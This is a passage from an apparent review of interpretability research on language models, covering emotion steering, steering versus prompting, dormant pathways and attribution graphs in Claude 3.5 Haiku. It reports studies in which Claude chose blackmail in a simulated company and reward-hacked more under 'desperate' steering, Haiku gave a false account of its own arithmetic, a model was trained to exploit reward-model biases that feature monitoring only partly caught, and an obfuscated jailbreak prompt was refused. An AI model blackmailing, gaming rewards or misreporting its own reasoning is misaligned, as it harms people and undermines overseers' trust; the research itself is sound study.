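Differences between the stories' plots do not cancel out. A story about a desperate person at work probably involves a deadline and no way out, unlike a story about a contented person at work. The "desperate" direction could therefore respond partly to situations in which someone is trapped, regardless of how anyone feels. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises this possibility in its title. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) examined the simpler contrast between positive and negative, using paired prompts with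 the same topic but opposite emotional tone. The measured effect changed sign significantly more often than chance, which topic detection alone would not explain.

The directions were active in passages that suited their names, even in text that had not been used to build them. The main axis of variation among them correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the next axis correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, meaning how agitated or calm it is. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports that the study also found separate representations for the speaker's emotion and the other person's, a distinction that a list of emotional vocabulary would not provide.

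Hollowell found a similar arrangement in Gemma, but the evidence from single tokens was much less clear. In a collection of 47,274 documents, 90 of the 171 directions reached their highest activation on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Random directions did so even more often. The name of the emotion appeared in 148 of the top documents, but activation peaked on that name in only nine. Sixteen directions for kinds of fear also shared most of their top passages. For example, "frightened" and "scared" had 19 of 20 in common. The directions do identify emotional passages, but their strongest activations don't distinguish between kinds of fear. An effect attributed to steering with one of these directions might therefore also occur when steering with a similar one.

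*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a study in which Claude had an opportunity to blackmail someone in a simulated company. Without steering, Claude did so in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers raised "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they steered the opposite way. Raising "desperate" also made Claude more likely to exploit flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking), while raising "calm" made this less likely. Suppressing positive emotions made Claude less sycophantic but harsher.

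These effects are hard to explain as just a change of vocabulary, since blackmail is a decision and the direction came from stories about other things. They support the third level of claim, influence on behaviour, but don't establish that desperation caused the 22% of cases that occurred without steering. Steering away from desperation subtracts more of it than was there and adds calm, and calm might prevent blackmail whatever originally caused it.

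Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning behaviour that is modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion and produced through abstract representations of emotion concepts. They do not conclude that Claude feels anything. They also caution that the directions may not "capture all or only the emotion concepts we intend", and that stories may favour stereotyped or explicit expressions of emotion.

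The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think that even "functional emotions" is an overstatement. In people, the same emotion produces varying patterns of brain activity, so a consistent "fear" direction looks to them more like a learned concept of fear than a state of fear. Fear also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and they see nothing comparable in a model whose computation has a fixed structure. Their first point supports the case that the direction represents an abstract concept. Their second is less certain, because a transformer's weights are fixed but it calculates from its activations how strongly to attend to each earlier token, so steering could narrow its attention. Goldenberg and Gross do not report measuring whether it does.

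Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief to these findings. There is strong evidence for use in the weak sense that changing the representation changes behaviour, but not yet for the coordinated effects on attention, memory and readiness to act that an emotion has. Coherence has partial support, because similar emotions have similar directions, but nobody has systematically tested whether the directions stay the same when the wording changes. Accuracy has no clear equivalent, since an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true or false.

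Other models also respond to emotion steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that all nine models it tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, moved in the expected direction. The effect sizes ranged from 16 to 7,591, mostly because the models' activations differ in scale and shape, so they don't show which models respond most strongly. They also measure the activation of the target emotion, which is weaker evidence than a change in what a model decides. Hong (2026) reproduced the first part of the Claude study on Llama 3.1 8B and met 9 of the 11 comparison criteria, but found that steering affected Llama's behaviour differently from Claude's.

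### A better-controlled case

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, steered models that read images as well as text. They built directions for six emotions and added them while the models looked at photographs of faces. To make strengths comparable, they set

$$\alpha = s\,\bar\rho$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average length of the activations at that layer and $s$ is usually 0.5 or −0.5.

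In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding an emotion's direction raised the log-probability of that emotion by 4.96 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 140. The log-probability of the other five emotions fell by 1.43, which cuts their probabilities to about a quarter. Random directions of the same size and directions at right angles to the emotions had almost no effect. Steering changed the model's answer about the person's emotion on 47% of images, but its answer about the person's gender on only 2%. Steering toward anger or fear also made the model judge the person more dangerous, and steering toward happiness made it judge the person safer.

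The researchers then built the directions from written stories, applied them to the photographs, and got similar results. The directions from stories and from faces had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, so a direction built from text can have a similar effect on images to one built from faces, even when the two differ considerably. This is good evidence that the model represents something more abstract than emotional words or facial features. It also means that two researchers could find quite different "anger" directions in one model and both be right about what those directions do.

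### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared autoencoder features with other ways of steering, using 500 concepts taken from feature labels for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, they gave the model ordinary instructions and steered it to bring the concept into its replies. A language model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

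$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which counts as zero if any of the three scores is zero. A fluent reply about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores nothing if the user asked for a recipe and didn't get one.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects the concept in text. The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

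| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than changing any feature, and the difference of averages did better than the autoencoder on both tests. For all methods, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

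The linear probe is among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering. This can happen because the best direction for detecting a concept is generally not the direction along which the model represents it. For example, suppose the model represents a concept along $c = (1, 0)$ and an unrelated property along $n = (1, 1)$. To detect the concept without interference, a probe needs a direction whose dot product is 1 with $c$ and 0 with $n$, which is $(1, -1)$. But $(1, -1) = 2c - n$, so adding it to an activation raises the concept and also suppresses the unrelated property.

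Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had been unfair to autoencoders because many of its labels were poor. They relabelled features by matching them to the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches that met their other criteria and chose a steering strength for each. On several of the sites, the features then steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615 in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

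This is a partial rebuttal. It shows that some autoencoder features steer well, but the selection favours popular topics with clear features, so it is weak evidence about an arbitrary feature in the dictionary. Performance barely fell when the selection dropped one of its criteria, an estimate of each feature's effect on the output. This result is more interesting for the meaning of features, because it shows that labels based only on what activated the features predicted what the features would make the model write about. Wu and colleagues had themselves noted that the original labels favoured individual tokens and missed higher-level abstractions.

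Neither result shows whether features represent concepts. A prompt changes many activations at once, in ways that training has prepared the model for, so prompting is a better way than steering to get a poem about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled form of damage to the model that is more useful for research than for products.

### Pushing activations out of range

The damage is easiest to see at high strength. With $s = 0.5$, Xing and colleagues add a vector half as long as a typical activation. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, the result is 12% longer than the original and points 27 degrees away from it. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation's typical component along a random direction is $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, of its length, so the added vector is 32 times as large. Activations usually have larger components along the directions of real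 concepts, but the comparison shows why researchers need to check the normal range for each direction. Most of the features in the Claude 3 Sonnet demonstrations were also set well beyond their normal ranges.

Changing a feature can push activations outside the range that later layers learned to process, and how those layers respond may then reveal little about how they normally work. Choi and Weber steered Llama 3 70B towards joy or anger after the instruction "Write one sentence." Three people rated the sentences from 1 to 10 for emotional tone and coherence, without knowing which emotion had been steered. Tone differed as intended, averaging 7.29 for joy and 1.08 for anger, but the joyful sentences scored 8.45 for coherence and the angry ones only 2.43. About half the words in the angry sentences were not recognisable English, and about 40% of the recognisable ones were expletives.

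Choi and Weber suggest that anger steering pushed the model's activations into a region they had never reached before, or that later training had changed how the model represents negative emotions. Either way, the result shows that the direction strongly affects tone, but it isn't evidence about how the model writes a coherent angry letter.

### Dormant pathways and exaggerated effects

An intervention can also succeed by using a connection that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, demonstrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, their activations are $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first neuron is not connected to the output. The second is connected but always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

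For an input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). Swapping along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for the source input, even though the swap didn't change the neuron that carries the information. Instead, it added half of the disconnected neuron's difference to the dormant neuron.

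To detect the illusion, researchers can split the direction into the part that can affect later layers and the part that cannot. In this example, the part that can is the second neuron. Swapping that neuron alone changes nothing, because it is zero for both inputs. If swapping only the part that can affect later layers works as well as swapping the whole direction, that is evidence against an illusion.

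Researchers disagree about how often this happens in language models. In a 2024 reply, Wu and others rejected the dormant-pathway explanation for one of the main cases. Grant and others reported in 2026 that interventions can push activations outside their normal range and activate hidden pathways. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general account of why trained directions can appear more effective than they are. It starts from published results in which swapping one part of an activation changed the output more than swapping all of it. In one study of sentiment, a single direction scored 109.8%, compared with 100% for the whole activation.

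For small changes, the effect of a swap on the output is roughly the dot product of the change with a vector $g$, which gives the output's sensitivity to each part of the activation. If $\Delta = h_s - h$ and the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are at right angles and together span the space, then

$$g \cdot \Delta = \sum_i (g \cdot v_i)(v_i \cdot \Delta)$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together have an opposite effect. In Makelov's network, the misleading direction changes the output by +4, the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$ changes it by −4, and the third neuron changes it by +4, for a total of +4. The misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so comparing the two would miss the problem, which is visible only when the effect is split into all three parts.

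A method that rewards larger effects during training will tend to find parts like these. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping in its value from a source input produces the source's answer. At the last activation before the output, copying the whole activation has the same effect as replacing the input. With the usual training objective, the learned direction had a larger effect than this on almost all tasks. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it changed the verdict on a film review three times as much as replacing the review did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input instead removed most of the excess. Earlier in the network, learned directions had effects even in some places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

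The emotion directions come from averages, with no training on their effects, so they avoid this bias. Steering can still exaggerate effects, because the researcher chooses $\alpha$.

### Talking about a topic and reasoning with it

Steering can change a model's words without involving most of its computation. The residual stream feeds directly into the next-token scores, so adding a direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$ raises the score of a token with output vector $u$ by $\alpha\,(v \cdot u)$, ignoring the final rescaling, even if the change doesn't affect any later layer's output. If $v \cdot u = 0.3$ for "bridge" and $\alpha = 10$, the score rises by 3, and the odds of "bridge" against a word that the direction doesn't affect rise about twentyfold. Getting a model to talk about bridges this way doesn't show that it is using any knowledge about them.

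Choi and Weber describe a related explanation from Sun and colleagues, called lexical mediation. Words typical of refusals lie in a region of low arousal and negative emotion, so steering towards or away from that region changes how often the model refuses by changing the probability of those words. In longer replies, steering can also affect behaviour through the text the model has already written. Once a steered model has written a desperate sentence, that sentence becomes part of its context, and any model might continue a desperate story with a desperate act.

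Researchers could separate these possibilities by turning off steering after the model has written its reasoning, or by making the steered and unsteered models continue from identical text, and checking whether the decision still differs. They could also ask for an answer whose words have no emotional content, such as A or B, and switch the meanings of the letters between trials. The judgements of danger in Xing and colleagues' experiment are a partial version of this second test, because "dangerous" isn't the name of an emotion. But "dangerous" and "angry" tend to occur together in text, so a shift towards "angry" could make "dangerous" more likely without the model inferring danger from anger.

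### Sufficient and necessary

Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour in a given context, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model classifies a film reviewer as displeased if the review is sarcastic or has a one-star rating. Adding either signal when both are absent changes the classification, but removing one has no effect when the other is present. Now suppose the model detects sarcasm only when signals for praise and a bad situation are both present. Removing the praise signal stops the detection, but adding it while the model reads a neutral text doesn't make the model detect sarcasm.

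| | Ablation impairs the behaviour | Ablation changes little |
|---|---|---|
| Steering produces the behaviour | The model probably uses the direction, if both effects are specific and occur at normal strengths | The direction can cause the behaviour, but the model may normally use another route, or a backup may have replaced it |
| Steering changes little | The behaviour may need the direction together with something else, or the ablation may have caused general damage | No evidence of use; the layer, strength or direction may be wrong |

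Most published steering results fill in only the upper row. Makelov's dormant neuron belongs in the upper right because raising it changes the output, but removing it does nothing, since it was already zero. Xing and colleagues provide evidence for the upper left. Removing the space spanned by their six emotion directions impaired normal recognition of emotions much more than removing a random space of the same size. Because the six directions were removed together, the result doesn't show that recognising anger depends on the anger direction. The random space was also a lenient comparison, because it probably contained much less of the activations' variation. A stricter comparison would remove directions unrelated to emotion along which the activations vary just as much.

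### Controls for a convincing intervention

A convincing experiment starts with a prediction about which answers will change and which will not. Researchers should find the direction on one set of texts and test it on another, as Xing and colleagues did with separate images. They should also choose the strength on different data from the data used to report results. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half. Without this separation, the best of 14 noisy results will look good even if none of the strengths works. The strengths tested should include the direction's range in ordinary text, and the effect should already be visible within that range.

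Adding random directions of equal size shows how much any disturbance would change a model's behavior, but it is a weak control for abstract concepts. For "desperate", better comparisons would be "afraid", "angry" and "sad", and a direction built from stories about people who are trapped but calm. If all of them raise the rate of blackmail equally, the cause is distress or the situation rather than desperation. Every comparison should also measure fluency, instruction following and performance on unrelated tasks, because a model that has become worse at everything may also become worse at restraining itself.

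To test a swap, researchers need to compare its effect with that of copying the whole activation, and check that the effect survives when they change only the readable part of the direction. For an ablation, they need to search for backup components. Ablations are most informative in cases where the model showed the behaviour without intervention. For the blackmail result, researchers would take the scenarios in which Claude chose blackmail without steering, reduce "desperate" to its usual level in a neutral conversation, keep "calm" unchanged, and measure how far the blackmail rate falls from 22%.

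## Evidence from tracing how features work together

Steering and ablation link a feature to a model's output but reveal little about the steps in between. If lowering "desperate" reduced the rate of blackmail, researchers would still not know what had activated "desperate", or which later features led from it to the decision. One sentence can activate thousands of features across the residual stream, as Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) point out in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, and a flat list of them would not show how they are related.

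### Who bit whom

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but differ in who bit whom. If a model represented each sentence by adding up directions for its concepts, both would have the same sum, dog + bit + man, because order does not affect addition. A model could instead have separate features for "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten", but it would then need a feature for every combination of word and role, and nothing would connect the two dog features.

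A tensor product representation solves this by multiplying before adding. Each word or concept (the filler) has a vector $f$, each role has a vector $r$, and the sentence is the sum of their products:

$$T = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}$$

The product $f r^{\top}$ is a grid that contains every entry of $f$ multiplied by every entry of $r$. Leaving out the verb, let dog be $(1, 0)$, man $(0, 1)$, biter $(1, 0)$ and bitten $(1, 1)$. The two sentences become

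$$T_{\text{dog bit man}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T_{\text{man bit dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the grid by the vector $u = (1, -1)$ gives the biter, because the dot product of $u$ is 1 with the biter role and 0 with the bitten role. The first grid gives $(1, 0)$, the dog, and the second gives $(0, 1)$, the man. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. A later layer could recover a filler this way in one linear step.

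In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested whether real models have this structure. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They trained filler and role vectors so that a linear transformation of $T$ matched a model's activations at the full stop. This transformation accounted for more than 60% of the variance in those activations in each of three language models, and more than 90% in three models built to encode whole sentences as vectors.

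The same vectors yield a sparse autoencoder without any further training. Its feature for "actor as subject" recovers whatever fills the subject role and compares it with the vector for "actor":

$$\text{reading} = f_{\text{actor}} \cdot (\hat{T}\, u_{\text{subject}})$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the grid estimated from the activation. Dictionaries built this way accounted for 96% of the variance on average. A feature was higher when its word and role were present than when they were absent in 95% to almost 100% of comparisons, against 73% to 98% for ordinary trained autoencoders. The comparison favours the constructed dictionaries, because the researchers supplied the correct list of words and roles. The result is more important for what it implies about dictionaries. "Actor as subject" and "actor as object" would be two unrelated entries in a feature list, even if the model built both from one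 vector for "actor".

Zhang and McCoy also computed the change in activations that should replace one subject with another, such as "actor" with "linguist". Patching with these computed changes had almost the same effect on the models' answers as patching with activations from a second run, with a correlation above 0.999. This is good evidence that the later layers can use the structure. It is less clear what the roles represent, because the subject is always the second word in the fixed template. A vector for "subject" might mark that position rather than the person who acts.

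*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used passive sentences to separate roles from grammar. It compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that kept the roles ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version that reversed them ("the author saved the lawyer"). People's judgements of similarity reflected the roles. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the similarity between activations reflected the grammar instead, and the researchers found little information about roles in any subset of the hidden units. Some attention heads, however, reliably tracked the roles whatever the grammar. These are older models, and a model can use information that has little effect on overall similarity. Still, the result suggests that models represent roles partly in how they move information between words,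 which a list of features at one position would miss.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for producing attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features contributed to one another and to the output when a model chose one token on one prompt.

The researchers begin by replacing the MLP layers with something easier to read. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder imitates a computation: it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, using a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ lists the feature activations at layer $k$, the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

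$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

where $W^{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions that layer $k$'s features write to layer $\ell$. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

These errors would build up from layer to layer. For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore add error terms, each equal to the difference between an MLP's real output and the predicted one. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale the stream at their values in the real model. The substitute then reproduces the model's output exactly on this prompt, but only because the error terms correct every error in its predictions.

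Once attention and rescaling are fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, and the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature active at 4 with a weight of 0.5, from a "say a capital" feature active at 3 with a weight of 0.4, and from error terms that contribute 0.8. The contributions are 2, 1.2 and 0.8, so readable features supply 80% of the total.

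Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. Pruning keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, while the share of behaviour explained falls by 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For a prompt about the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", they combined three features for different uses of "digital", because only the word's first letter mattered. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions, using MLP neurons as the basic units.

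The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers change features in the real model, often by setting a group of them to the negative of their normal values, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Recalling a capital in two steps

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised this answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin".

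When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the "say a capital" features barely changed. Haiku then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the Texas features remained active, but Haiku's completions were no longer capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

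The last test resembles the Othello experiments because geography determines in advance what the new answer should be. The graph measures the features' contributions at their normal strengths, and the interventions confirm the direction of those contributions. Together they support the fourth level of claim, that the model's own computation used the Texas features, but only for this one prompt. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route. Replacing Texas with a place that was not a US state sometimes required stronger interventions, possibly because those features fitted the circuit less well.

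The graph also shows that a feature's role can be narrower than its label. One Texas feature responds to text about the state's law and government, but that part of its meaning was irrelevant to the capital.

### "Opposite" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three pruned graphs. Features in the middle layers were shared across languages more often than those near the input or output, and more often in Haiku than in a smaller model.

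The researchers could change the operation, the word it applied to and the language separately. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt produced a suitable synonym in each language. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features produced the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The model therefore separately represents at least some of the parts that a tensor product representation would treat as roles and fillers.

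Agreement across languages with few words in common is strong evidence that the features respond selectively to the concept. The edits also show that the features influence behaviour. The evidence that Haiku normally uses them as the graph suggests is weaker, because "synonym" took over only at about four times its natural strength. The crucial connection from "opposite" to "large" also appears to work by changing which positions attention heads attend to, which the method does not trace. English is something like a default in the shared representation, since the features for saying "large" have a stronger direct effect on the English words than on their equivalents in other languages.

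### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led Haiku to write a different line ending in "habit", and injecting a feature for "green" gave a line ending in "green". The same change at any other position had no effect on the final word. The "rabbit" features also helped the model choose "like" earlier in the line, which set up the comparison. Suppression changed both the ending and the words leading up to it, so the evidence supports the fourth level of claim for this poem. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made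 the line end in that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked the features or the model does not always plan.

Smaller models seem to work differently. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran similar interventions on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Each intervention worked at only one position, at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word. The interventions raised the new word's probability enough to change the model's output in only two combinations. In one set of tests at the line break, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

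Jacopin found features by the words they promote, a method that could miss a plan stored in another form. A further test avoided this problem by replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The models could still retrieve the original rhyme word from the earlier line when it was needed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes such a process, in which a model does little planning at the start of the second line, and features that detect the approaching end of the line then direct its attention back to the rhyme.

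Jacopin takes the result to limit how far the finding generalises, not to refute it. That seems right, since Haiku is much larger and planning may appear only in larger models. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the whole experiment on Haiku, and nothing in the graph for one poem indicated that smaller models would behave differently.

### Addition, and the model's account of it

The same research identified the two pathways that Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, which Beckmann and Queloz cite as an example of parallel mechanisms. One feature on the last-digit pathway responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table.

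There is a mathematical reason for this intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature's input $p$ is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on both pairs on the left, which would make the total positive. But then at least one of the pairs on the right, which add up to 4 and 6, would activate it too. So no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step.

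The interventions mostly confirmed the graph. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the correct tens digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning would predict 92. The lookup-table feature was also active in astronomical tables and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to give the year for volume 36 of a journal founded in about 1960, and replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with "9 plus 9" changed its answer from 1995 to 1998. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a feature represents something general, since few readers would recognise the citation as an addition problem. The result supports the fourth level of claim in two very different settings.

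When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, including the rough estimate of the total, but not the carrying procedure. The graph has error terms, so it cannot prove that no carrying took place. The simplest explanation, though, is that the model learned to add from training on answers and learned to describe addition from explanations written by people, and nothing forced the two to agree. The model could therefore give a false account without any intention to mislead.

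### Ideas that the prompt does not mention

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a prompt describing a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check. The prompt did not name preeclampsia, the condition these findings suggest, but features for it were active and promoted the answer "visual disturbances". When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder, the other diagnosis in the graph. At least in this textbook case, the features influenced the answer as a diagnosis should.

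Another experiment, closer to the question of motives, used a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's replies during training. One bias favoured adding a second poem about the poem the user had requested. Suppressing features related to these biases reduced the probability of such an addition from about 48% to 12%. But the features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, so their activity alone could not identify a biased reply. For another bias, adding chocolate to recipes, most of the effect came through pathways that did not involve these features. A developer who monitored only these features would therefore see only part of how the trained goal affected the model.

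None of the cases traces sarcasm or inner conflict, and none reaches the fifth level of claim, that a feature works as the human concept does. The researchers could predict what Haiku should output if it had used "Texas" or "6 plus 9", because the right answers follow from geography and arithmetic. They would need similarly precise predictions for irony or reluctance.

### What the graphs leave out

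Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the published accounts cover a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The researchers present their cases as existence proofs and acknowledge that the limits of their tools biased which cases they selected. The Dallas example therefore shows that two-step recall can happen inside Haiku, but not how often it does.

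Error terms have no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops. In one test, Haiku was asked to write a program to steal passwords, in a request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. This is a serious weakness for safety work because transcoders learn from typical text and are likely to do worst on unusual text, which people often write when they try to get around a model's safety training.

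The method also shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to those particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but omits the reason, which is that "Sally" followed "Aunt" the last time. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

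Attention is hard to trace because it depends on pairs. A head compares a query vector $q$ from the current position with a key vector $k$ from an earlier one, and the score is

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the two vectors. Both are sums of contributions from features, so 235 active features at each position would give 55,225 pairs to examine, for one head and one pair of positions. Training can reduce the problem. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a model with sparse attention needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the connections in its graphs.

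The gap matters particularly for roles. If a model reads "the dog bit the man" and has to name the victim, a graph might connect "man" to the answer without showing why attention selected the man and not the dog. Denning and colleagues found information about roles mainly in attention heads, which this method explains least well.

The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks about a person. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, which helps explain why the model answers. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name.

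### From one prompt to the whole model

Two graphs can contain different features and still describe the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Different, narrower features promoted "during" on different prompts, so counting shared features would underestimate how general the mechanism is.

A transcoder also provides connections that do not depend on the prompt. The fixed connection between two features is the dot product of what the earlier feature writes and what the later one reads:

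$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} w_{s}^{\text{dec},\,\ell}\Big) \cdot w_{t}^{\text{enc}}$$

where the sum covers the layers between them. For addition, these connections were informative: features for "say a number ending in 5" received input from both "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8". Elsewhere, most were hard to interpret. With millions of features sharing one stream, two that are never active together can have a large connection by accident. Researchers can filter out such accidents by checking which features occur together, but this also hides cases where one feature always keeps another switched off. The fixed connections do not include attention either.

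### What a feature does, according to the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also work from fixed weights, but ask the simpler question of which output tokens each feature directly promotes. They multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They count a feature as readable if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "ice", "frozen", "chilled" and "freezer".

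By this measure, an average of 24% of features per layer were readable in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median for one layer of each model. Half the features at that layer therefore pass each test, and the share passing all three could range from 12.5% if the tests were independent to 50% if they were identical. For Gemma 2 9B, looser cut-offs raised the figure to 51% and stricter ones lowered it to 10%. The pattern across layers changed much less with the cut-offs. In Gemma, readable features were most common near the input and the output. In Llama, they were almost absent from the early layers but made up more than half of the features in the last layer.

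To check that these effects occur when the model runs, Liu and Deng removed readable features one at a time on the texts that activated them most. The score of a feature's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing an unreadable feature of similar size changed the same token's score by only 0.02 to 0.13. The test confirms that the weights predict which token a readable feature affects, but it doesn't show that the other features do little, because there was no reason to expect them to affect that token.

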